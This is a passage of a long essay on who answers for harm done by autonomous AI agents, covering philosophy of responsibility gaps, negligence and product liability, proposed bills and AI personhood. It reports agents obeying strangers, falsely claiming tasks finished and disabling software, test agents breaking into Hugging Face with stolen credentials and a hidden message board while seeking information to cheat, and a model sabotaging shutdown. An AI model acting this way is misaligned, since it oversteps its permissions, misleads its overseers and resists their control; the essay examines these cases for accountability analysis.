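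Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply tracking to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian while a safety operator sat inside. Prosecutors charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The two philosophers think it is too simple to blame only her. Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed the tests to attract technology companies. Both decisions shaped how the car behaved, so Uber and the authorities seem to share the blame and owe the public an explanation.

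In that case the remedy gives convincing grounds for blaming more people. It helps less where everyone took proper care, and its proponents accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. They also accept that many autonomous systems may be incompatible with meaningful human control, such as those that can reprogram themselves in ways that no longer reflect the reasons of their designers or users. The remedy for such a system is presumably not to use it, an option Matthias had dismissed as unrealistic.

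### The replies to Matthias

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the conclusion. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises his reasoning. Either the harm can be traced to a responsible human, and then nothing is missing, or no human or machine is a fitting target for blame, and then it was a mistake to demand one. Tigard therefore rejects Matthias's unstated premise that something is missing when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm.

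This argument is persuasive about lightning, which kills people without leaving a gap in responsibility, but less so about harm from a machine that an organisation chose to use. Tigard allows for that choice by pointing to measures people can take afterwards against designers, programmers or users, and to changes they can make to the technology. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a paper on developers' responsibility for neural networks, objects that when nobody can see how a network works, it is hard to match measures against its designers to the harm it caused. It adds that debugging the network afterwards does not control the risk that developers will release unsafe products.

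Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, reject the premise that blame requires knowledge and control, at least in the strict form that Matthias needs. People constantly act without full knowledge or control, and if that removed responsibility, they would rarely be responsible for anything. Vallor and Vierkant justify blame partly on the grounds that it helps people become more responsible. If customers blame a manager for never asking how the agent handles gifts, she will probably ask next time. This justification risks allowing unfair blame, because blaming someone who could not have done better may also teach her colleagues to be careful.

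Another reply accepts both premises and agrees that nobody is to blame, but holds that someone is still responsible. Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but most people would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Goetze's *Mind the Gap* applies a related idea, called moral entanglement, to people who build autonomous systems. They can have reason to take responsibility for the harm a system does even if they are not to blame for it. In the shop, the head of customer service could say that the thirty refunds were her department's doing and that she will put them right, without admitting fault.

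This describes decent behaviour well, but a customer needs more than the hope that someone decent will come forward. The shop can offer more by making the response part of somebody's job. Kiener (2025) sees the opposite problem to Matthias's. Kiener holds that many people are responsible for the harm AI causes, and calls this responsibility abundance. On that view, the shop, its supplier and the model's developer might all owe the customer a response, and the problem would be that each waits for the others.

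Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they are always bad. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which a person has to sacrifice one serious moral claim for another, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients. Whoever chooses will feel guilt, and others may blame her for a choice that had no right answer. If she passed the choice to someone else, that person would suffer instead. A machine would not suffer, so Danaher thinks it may sometimes be better to let a reliable machine decide and to hold nobody responsible for the choice.

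The obvious objection is that the hospital's managers still chose to use the machine. Danaher reports that the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci goes further, holding that they lose none of their responsibility for the outcome. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator. They may have been right to go to her even if she decided badly, and the point of using an arbitrator is to separate the choice to go to her from the decision she makes. He accepts that companies could abuse his argument by passing off ordinary decisions as tragic ones. He proposes that they justify the delegation openly beforehand and that social insurance funds pay for unexpected harm.

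Few refund decisions are tragic in this sense. The shop either owes the customer the money or doesn't, and it can usually find out which. Danaher's argument therefore gives the shop no reason to welcome a responsibility gap.

### Blaming the nearest person

If people badly want someone to blame, they may choose the wrong person. Elish (2016) studied how this happens in accidents involving automated systems in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over what the technology did absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

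One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable readings. One of them held the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to treat as valid, and started again when he correctly lowered the nose.

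The pilots did make serious errors, and public accounts of the crash focused on those errors. Elish also looks at the conditions behind them. Automation did most of the flying, so crews had little practice flying by hand, and it then returned control to the pilots at the most difficult moment. An article in MIT Technology Review draws a parallel with the Uber crash, where the safety operator's job was to watch a car that mostly drove itself.

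The shop could create a moral crumple zone with good intentions. Suppose it follows the advice to name a responsible person and chooses a clerk, who has an hour a day to review the agent's payments. At two minutes each, she can check 30 of the 400. If one of the other 370 goes to a fraudster, the shop can blame her because her name is on the log, but she could not have stopped the payment. The manager who gave her only an hour could have given her more time or reduced the agent's scope.

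The named human therefore also needs the information to notice a problem, the time to look at it and the power to stop the agent. If the shop will not give her these, responsibility for the payments belongs with whoever made that decision.

### Owner, user and provider in *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes an experiment that shows how one failure can have many contributors. The AI agents had email accounts, a chat service, long-term memory and unrestricted command-line access, all on isolated machines. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

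The study distinguishes three roles. The owner is the delegator and deployer. She sets up the agent, shapes its behaviour through written instructions and permissions, and can change or revoke those permissions. The provider, like a developer, supplies the underlying model and shapes the agent's behaviour through training. Everyone else who deals with the agent is a non-owner.

In some of the study's eleven main cases, agents obeyed non-owners who had no authority over them. In others, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. One agent faced a conflict over keeping information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without reliably checking that the sensitive information was gone.

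Shapira and colleagues describe accountability, delegated authority and responsibility for the resulting harm as unresolved questions, and call on lawyers, policymakers and researchers to take them up. They give no rule for dividing responsibility among the three parties, but they use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, which excludes the agent itself.

The email case looks more like Kiener's abundance than Matthias's gap. The owner gave the agent wide access but not the one tool the job needed. The provider had trained a model that took a drastic step when a modest one was unavailable. A non-owner who pressed the agent into such a step would also share the blame. Each could have acted differently, though perhaps none could have predicted exactly what the agent would do.

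The agents could also edit the files containing their own operating instructions, so conversations could change how they behaved later. This supports Matthias's argument. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed during use, so it does not learn in quite the way that Matthias's lifts do. But if an agent can rewrite its instructions, its owner may no longer know which instructions it is following.

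The researchers were looking for failures, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible, so the study does not show how often a shop should expect one. It does make it harder for the shop to claim that it could not have foreseen one. An owner who was surprised in 2025 to find an agent obeying a stranger had a reasonable excuse, but the problem is now public knowledge, so someone who gives an agent similar access today has much less of one. Some responsibility gaps should therefore close as evidence accumulates, even if the machines become no easier to predict.

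### Whether accountability needs blame

Much of this dispute concerns what responsibility is for. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) connect it to an older debate about resentment, gratitude and the other attitudes people take towards those who harm or help them. If being responsible essentially means being a fitting target for such attitudes, a harm with no fitting target leaves a gap. But somebody can be responsible without deserving resentment if responsibility means having duties after a harm.

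Those who think accountability needs blame can point to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's argument that blame expresses a victim's justified anger, reinforces shared rules and gives people a reason to take care. An insurance payment does little of this, and it may leave the victim feeling that nobody took the wrong seriously.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, is sceptical that responsibility based on blame is as vital as this debate tends to assume. Demanding answers can serve some of the same purposes, and Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, treats it as an important part of holding someone responsible. Aviation has long separated demanding answers from assigning blame. Under international rules, air accident investigations are meant to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. Investigators can still require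 a detailed explanation of what went wrong, and their recommendations have changed how manufacturers build aircraft and how airlines train crews.

If accountability needs blame, as the stricter answer holds, the shop should let the refund agent make only those payments for which some person has enough understanding of the risks, and enough control, to deserve blame if they go wrong. Otherwise it would have to narrow the agent's scope or keep the clerks. The thirty misdirected refunds would show that the arrangement was defective, even though every customer got her money back, because the fault lay in an update that nobody at the shop could inspect.

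If a duty to explain, repair and prevent is enough, the shop may use the agent despite such faults, provided that a named manager has that duty and the means to carry it out. But the shop may start to treat errors as a running cost. Thirty refunds of at most £50 cost at most £1,500, and if a better check costs more than that, a shop that only has to pay will be tempted to skip it.

This risk is a reason to take the duty to prevent seriously, and blame can help with that. A manager may be blameless for the first thirty refunds. But if she then refuses to explain them, delays the repayments or leaves the agent running with the same fault, it is fair to blame her even on Matthias's premises, because she controls those decisions and knows what they may lead to. Accountability without initial blame therefore seems sufficient for refunds. It is much less satisfactory for the soldiers in Sparrow's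 example, because nobody can undo their deaths.

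## The view that the developer should answer for more

The thirty misdirected refunds came from a fault in the supplier's update, but the supplier lost nothing unless its contract with the shop made it pay. Some lawyers, campaigners and politicians think the firms that build AI systems should bear more of this cost. Their view concerns who should bear the loss in the end, and whom a victim can sue if she has never dealt with the shop. The shop could still have a duty to its customers under this view.

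### What the developer knows and controls

Training shapes a model's dispositions, the ways it tends to act when its instructions do not cover a situation. A shop can tell the model never to pay the same order twice, but the developer's training largely determines how reliably the model follows that instruction.

The developer is also best placed to learn how its system fails. Suppose the hypothetical refund agent misreads a shoe size as a price once in every 50,000 requests. A shop with 400 requests a day would see this about three times a year and might put it down to a typing error. A developer with 1,000 such customers would see it eight times a day if it collected their reports. Once it found the cause, it could protect every customer with one correction. Without that correction, each shop would have to work around a fault in a program it cannot inspect.

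Developers can often absorb a loss more easily too. A week of losses could ruin a small shop, whereas the developer could add a few pounds to each subscription or buy insurance. This argument is weaker for rare disasters that hit many customers at once, because such disasters could also ruin the developer and its insurer. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event discussed compulsory insurance for such risks, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which operators of US nuclear reactors buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund.

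People who otherwise have different views support developer liability. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted model liability laws. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who prefers lawsuits to new regulation, told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent thinks existing law is enough, but that depends on what a victim has to prove.

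### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

A claim in negligence generally has four elements, which Keith lists as a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of a reasonable precaution as an inequality. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

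B < P × L

Suppose the supplier of the refund agent could test every update thoroughly for £200,000 a year. Without the tests, there is a 30% chance each year of a faulty update that costs customers £2 million in total. The expected annual loss is 0.3 × £2 million, or £600,000, which is more than the tests cost, so skipping them would be negligent by Hand's measure. Judges seldom have such figures, but they weigh the same considerations.

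Negligence law is hard on victims. They must show what the developer did wrong, although the developer holds most of the evidence. They also recover nothing if the developer took reasonable care.

Under strict liability, a developer is liable for the harm its model causes even if it took reasonable care. Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that this would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. Negligence can create a similar incentive, because a well-informed supplier that expected courts to enforce either rule would spend £200,000 on precautions to avoid £600,000 of harm. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the two rules differ mainly in who bears the harm that remains after sensible precautions. Victims bear it under negligence, whereas strict liability places it on the supplier, which then has to raise its price or sell less of a risky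 product. That is useful if the remaining harm is large, but it can also discourage a product whose benefits go mostly to people who do not pay for it.

Product liability makes a manufacturer answer for defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, as when a car leaves the factory without a brake bolt. A design defect makes the design itself unsafe, and a warning defect is a failure to warn of a danger. Copies of a program are normally identical, so claims about software mostly concern design and warnings. In many US states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For the refund agent, this might be a version that compares the card number with the original order before it pays. The test resembles Hand's inequality, but the court examines the product rather than the maker's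 conduct.

US courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that such systems can change after release and that developers, data providers, deployers and users all influence them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed, without deciding whether the company was liable. Dickinson Wright treats the ruling as a sign of where courts are heading.

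In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring software was the employer's agent and so could be liable for discrimination. Under the *Restatement*, a program cannot be a legal agent, but the firm that supplies it can.

Developers are also easier to find than the people who misuse their products. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, describes a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that a chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. Users had typed the requests, but her suit names only X.AI, the chatbot's developer.

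### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the loss, and others don't have to take more expensive precautions.

The following figures are invented for a case in which 1,000 shops use the same refund agent, and either the supplier or the shops could completely prevent each kind of loss.

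| Cause of the loss | Expected loss a year | Cost to the supplier of preventing it | Cost to the 1,000 shops together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update sends refunds to the wrong cards | £600,000 | £200,000, to test each update | £800,000, for a check at every shop |
| Shops give the agent a key to their whole payment account | £1,500,000 | £1,000,000, to inspect every shop's set-up | £100,000, to issue narrower keys |

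If the shops bear the cost of faulty updates, each expects to lose £600 a year but would have to spend £800 to avoid it, so a sensible shop does nothing. The £600,000 loss continues every year, even though £200,000 of testing would stop it. If the supplier bears the loss, it runs the tests, and the supplier and its customers together are £400,000 better off.

The law may need to intervene even though each shop could pay the supplier an extra £200 for a tested version and still save £400. A shop that cannot inspect the agent has no easy way to confirm that the supplier ran the tests. Such a bargain also leaves out people who are not customers, such as a courier whose website the agent overloads.

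The second row gives the best argument for leaving much of the liability with deployers. A supplier cannot see which key a shop has issued, what instructions it has added or how much is at stake. The same model may write birthday messages for one customer and move money for another. If the supplier had to pay for every loss, a shop would have little reason to spend £100 on a narrower key, and the supplier would spend £1 million on inspections to avoid losing £1.5 million.

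With these figures, making the supplier liable for everything costs £1.2 million a year in tests and inspections. Making the shops liable for everything costs £700,000, because they issue narrower keys but tolerate the faulty updates. If the supplier answers for updates and the shops answer for keys, the cost falls to £300,000. With other figures, full supplier liability could be cheaper than full shop liability, but neither could be cheaper than assigning each loss to the party that can prevent it most cheaply, provided that courts can tell the causes apart.

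A supplier may also be able to change its product so that preventing losses depends less on the deployer's care. If £50,000 of engineering would stop the agent from running with a key that grants too much access, the supplier becomes the party that can prevent both kinds of loss at lower cost. A deployer's control over access is therefore a reason to ask what the product allowed, but it does not by itself show that the deployer should pay.

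Courts can keep both parties careful by reducing a claimant's compensation in proportion to her own carelessness. A shop that issued an unnecessarily broad key would then recover only part of its loss from the supplier. If the victim is a third party, courts can let her claim the full amount from either firm and leave the two to divide it, a rule known as joint and several liability.

### Terms that make the customer "solely responsible"

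Firms can undo much of this by contract. In the example, the "solely responsible" clause that Dickinson Wright quotes would shift the £600,000 loss back to the shops. The shops might get a lower price in exchange, but the supplier would still have little reason to run the tests.

These terms matter more because US product liability law generally does not compensate purely financial loss. A shop that has only lost money on misdirected refunds would normally have to rely on its contract with the provider, and that contract excludes the claim.

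Such terms have a reasonable defence. A provider of a general-purpose model may charge a hospital and a comedy writer the same price for the same amount of text. If it had to insure every use, the writer would help pay for the hospital's risks. This supports limiting damages or charging more for dangerous uses, but it is a much weaker reason to exclude liability for faults that only the provider can find. Dickinson Wright's example concerns one provider's terms, so it does not show how many developers exclude as much liability.

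Several proposals would restrict these terms. The Future of Life Institute's model product liability law would void any business-to-business contract that shifts liability onto others from a frontier developer (a firm that trains the most capable models). The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would make developers' terms unenforceable if they waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*.

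### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI, the developer, had no customer to share responsibility with. It had trained the model, designed the test, supplied the access and built the containment.

Besides exploiting the unknown vulnerability, the agents used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", including seeking secret information that would help it cheat.

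OpenAI reported on 21 July that its agents were behind the attack. METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities of AI models, later investigated. According to a summary by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. Soham Mehta, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, told the panel covered by Keith that the agents had turned a package manager, a tool for downloading software, into the board. Mehta's account gives more weight than OpenAI's to the agents' attempts to find out how they were being judged in the test.

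The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack. According to Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, they found that no human had approved or directed it and that the agents had recognised it as outside their assigned scope. Stating the scope more clearly would therefore probably not have been enough, because nothing enforced it.

Hugging Face could perhaps have done more to protect itself, since the agents exploited numerous weaknesses in its systems. But it could not repair a vulnerability that nobody knew about, and it had no part in the test. OpenAI was the party best able to prevent the attack. The panel asked whether OpenAI had isolated the environment properly, monitored the agents and acted quickly enough, which are the questions a court would ask in a negligence case.

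The case strongly supports holding developers responsible for systems they run themselves, but it offers little evidence about how to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer such as a shop or a hospital, because no deployer had given these agents local access or instructions.

### Telling the people affected

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but other victims may depend on the developer to learn what happened. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public registry of code, to stop accepting new users. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later traced the attack to OpenAI agents and that OpenAI said it was investigating. OpenAI agents also targeted an Australian government website with health information. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities.

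A delay in telling those affected can add to the harm. A website's owner who knows about an intrusion can cancel stolen credentials, search for planted code and warn the people whose records are at risk. The Australian patients whose information the site held had no dealings with OpenAI and no reason to ask it anything. If an agent reaches such records, the developer's own logs may be the quickest way to identify the people in them.

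Stricter liability could make firms slower to notify victims, because a firm that expects to pay when its victims find out has a reason not to tell them. A duty to notify therefore needs its own deadline and penalty. Data breach laws already provide these for some exposures of personal information, but an agent can do a lot of damage without exposing any. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI firms to report incidents and repair the harm. Stanciuc quotes its warning that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but a warning does not give victims grounds to sue.

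### Lawsuits and the problem of intent

Two lawsuits against OpenAI followed its agents' intrusions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is fighting the claim. According to Dickinson Wright, the company cites its published technical report, a slowdown in its development work and its decision to hold back a model that failed its safety standards. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wants an injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party.

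Criminal charges look less likely. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the published reports on the attack, they would read like a criminal indictment that included a confession. But Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the US Justice Department's computer crime section, would not bring a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Both views appear in Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had told the agents to practise hacking inside the test, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

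Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim ignorance. This argument is persuasive for negligence, which depends on what a careful firm would have foreseen, but less so for a hacking charge, because knowing that an agent might break into some computer is different from knowing that it is breaking into a particular one.

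Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it and "no one could be liable under current law". Negligence might still cover many of these cases, but victims would have to prove it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

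### Ways to divide responsibility

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a method in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes how he follows a harm back through five layers of human choice. They can be applied to the invented shop as follows:

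| Layer | The choice | A possible failure with the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | The developer rewards finished refunds, whether or not they are correct |
| Training and alignment | Data, design and feedback | The training data contains few returns of gifts |
| Deployment | Audience, permissions and safeguards | The shop issues a key to its whole payment account |
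| Use | Instructions and attempts to manipulate the system | A customer invents a missing parcel |
| Continuing care | Monitoring and response | The supplier ignores reports of misread shoe sizes |

At each layer Hilbert asks whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm and how to divide the responsibility. Taking part in the chain is not enough to make someone liable. His questions are useful because under them a developer cannot settle the matter just by pointing to the customer's prompt, nor can a shop by pointing to the model. They do not give each party's share of responsibility as a percentage, and a court would still have to decide how much a bad key mattered compared with a bad update.

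Hilbert accepts that it would often be hard to find out who was responsible for a harm, because supply chains involve many firms, the evidence is inside opaque systems, the systems change, and litigation is slow. He suggests a rebuttable presumption, under which a company whose system caused foreseeable harm would have to show that it had taken adequate care. He also draws an analogy with US hazardous waste law, which can make one polluter pay for a whole clean-up if nobody can separate its share. Both ideas help victims, but the second could make a minor contributor pay for someone else's mistake unless it can recover the money.

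In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) start from control over access rather than compensation. They consider a user who lets an AI agent use her account on a website, and ask whether the website, the user or a certification scheme should decide if the agent is allowed access. They define a delegation right as authority that the user can revoke, that covers only what her account already allows and that leaves the account in her name.

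Zhang and Xu's mathematical model has three parties: the user, the agent's provider and the platform. Each invests before they bargain over the gains. If the platform can shut agents out at will, users and providers invest too little, because the platform can demand a share of the value once they have invested. If users can always insist on access, providers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore favour a conditional arrangement in which a platform would have to accept any agent that met standards for authorisation, auditing, security and accountability, but could refuse others.

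| Who decides | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | It can protect its systems and other users | It can shut out useful agents to protect its own business |
| User | Users and providers have more reason to invest | Providers do not bear all the risks they create |
| Certification scheme | Safe agents get access and platforms can refuse the rest | It depends on standards that someone can verify |

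Certification would require a provider to show that its agent is safe before any harm occurs, which liability alone does not do. Zhang and Xu's simulations use illustrative values, so they do not establish how much a real certification scheme would save. Liability would still be needed, because a certified agent can fail.

### Bills in Congress and the EU directive

The US bills divide liability between developers and deployers differently. A discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would make developers liable for financial as well as physical harm, as Stone (2026) explains in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*. The narrower AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Murphy, concerns hacking and sets duties for developers and for operators, who run the agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents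 Liable for Hacking*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

| Measure | When a developer would be liable | When a deployer would be liable | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or strict liability | If it substantially modifies the system without permission or intentionally misuses it | Introduced in September 2025 |
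| Blackburn draft | Negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty | As a developer, if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system | Discussion draft of March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | If it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards | If it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
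| CLAIM Act | For harm, even if it took reasonable care | Not its main concern | Draft of October 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | If a defective product causes harm that the directive covers | Generally only if it substantially modifies the product | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

Substantial modification is a poor test of a deployer's responsibility for an agent. A shop that gives an agent a key to its whole payment account has neither modified the product nor intentionally misused it, even though issuing that key is the shop's most dangerous decision. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could also ask a court to dismiss the claim if the victim could sue a solvent developer, unless the deployer was independently liable. The pressure on shops to be careful about access would then have to come from ordinary negligence law.

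The AI Agent Accountability Act comes closer to the actual problem, but MeriTalk's summary refers to an agent that "recklessly" causes damage, and recklessness normally describes a person who knows about a risk and takes it anyway. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's own plan to make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly, which makes more sense. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability and would have had trouble denying that it knew about that ability, so a case like the Hugging Face one would depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable.

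None of the US measures is law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in mid-October that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law and would not sit again until after the November elections. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the Hawley and Murphy bill as a proposal.

The EU directive is further along and applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A manufacturer cannot escape liability for a defect in an update under its control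 by arguing that the original version was safe. It also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to victims.

The directive covers much less of the harm described so far than this suggests. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. PocketOS could not claim under it for a deleted business database. Neither the invented shop nor its customers could recover the thirty misdirected refunds under the directive, because the loss is purely financial. A patient could claim if a defective AI system gave her the wrong dose.

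### The evidence that would settle the dispute

Developers and deployers disagree partly about fairness, but much of their disagreement is about who could have prevented particular incidents, and at what cost. Public accounts of incidents rarely include this information. To establish it, investigators would need to record what each party knew beforehand, which precautions it could have taken and what they would have cost.

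Railway may have been the company that could most easily have prevented the PocketOS deletion, though it was neither the developer nor the deployer. It could have offered narrower tokens or asked for confirmation before deleting a volume, and either change would have protected all its customers. On its founder's account, PocketOS could easily have kept the token out of the file if it had known what the token could do. Anthropic or Cursor might have made the agent stop when it encountered the credential mismatch, but nobody outside those firms knows how hard that would have been or how reliably it would have worked.

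The Common Dreams article proposes compulsory reports that would let independent investigators reconstruct what an agent did, what it was permitted to do and which safeguards failed. The METR and Redwood investigation shows that such work is possible when a developer cooperates. Such investigations would be far more useful for deciding who should pay if they included what each missed precaution would have cost.

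Comparing deployers that use the same model would also help assign responsibility. If 900 of the 1,000 hypothetical shops misdirected refunds in the week after an update, including shops with narrow keys and good monitoring, the supplier should bear the loss. If only twenty shops had losses, and all twenty had issued a key to their whole payment account while the other 980 used the same version without trouble, most of the responsibility would belong to those twenty. They could still ask why the supplier had let the agent run with such a key.

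## The view that AI systems could carry duties of their own

Shops, suppliers and hosting companies can share a loss because the law already treats each of them as a party. Some lawyers and philosophers think an AI system could become one too. Their three proposals are easy to confuse because each would make the system "responsible" in some sense. With legal personhood, the hypothetical refund agent would own money, and a customer could sue it and collect from that money. With law-following AI, the agent would own nothing, but the law would forbid it to cheat customers and would require its developer to build it to obey. With moral responsibility, the agent would deserve blame for cheating customers, regardless of the law. Any one of these could apply to a system without the other two.

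### Electronic persons and algorithmic corporations

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name, such as a human being or a company. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that a state could almost certainly extend this status to AI systems, and that other states would probably recognise it. But most legal persons other than individual humans are groups of humans. The exceptions also depend on people. For example, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and the river acts through appointed representatives.

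The best-known official suggestion is in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose new liability law. Parliament worried that when a robot made its own decisions, existing rules might not identify who had to pay. One of the six options it listed to explore was a legal status, "in the long run", that would make the most sophisticated robots electronic persons responsible for making good the damage they caused. Others included compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The resolution endorsed electronic personhood less than its reputation suggests, because it also held that, at least for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

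The EU did not adopt the suggestion. The resolution did not bind the Commission, which only had to give reasons if it refused, as the law firm Dentons explained. In 2018 more than 150 specialists signed an open letter against electronic personhood. A year later, an expert group appointed by the Commission found such personhood unnecessary, because existing people and organisations could answer for the harm. Parliament took the same position in a 2020 resolution on AI liability. The laws the EU has since passed place their duties on providers, deployers and manufacturers.

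Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, revive and develop the idea. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and make contracts, and victims could sue it. The law would require the owners to disclose their identities. A digital certificate would identify each action as the A-corp's, and the AI system in charge could issue narrower permissions to other systems, such as authority to spend up to $100. An A-corp could not defend itself by claiming that an agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise any smaller actor inside the A-corp.

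The best argument for A-corps concerns harm that careful humans cannot prevent. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Wal-Mart may be rightly liable, but holding it solely liable would be perverse, because the employee knew his own plans and could easily have stopped. AI agents likewise make many decisions that their owners never see, and checking them all would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Whatever an agent's goals are, it needs money and computing power to pursue them. If a court could take these away, a competent agent would do better by avoiding harm, whether or not it had feelings. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) also argues that an AI system with property has something to lose.

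But a court would have to take the money from the right system, which could be hard because AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) asks whose legal obligations would survive if two systems merged. Arbel and colleagues avoid such puzzles by attaching liability to whatever acts under the certificate. They expect a system that holds a certificate to share control only with systems that have the same goals, and they expect badly run A-corps to go broke. Both expectations are plausible but concern a market that does not exist.

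Some evidence suggests that threats to a model's operation can affect its behaviour, but not in a reassuring way. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told they would never run again. An agent with money to lose might similarly hide harm it had caused, and DeBardeleben notes that penalties could deter an AI system only if institutions imposed them reliably.

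### Legal duties without personhood

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that an entity can have duties without having rights. The law already protects some people who owe few or no duties, such as young children and patients in a coma, and they think the reverse is also possible. They use the term "legal actor" for anything that the law treats as capable of acting and subjects to duties, even if it has no rights. They acknowledge that the historical example is slavery, which they reject as a model, and that it may be hard to withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely.

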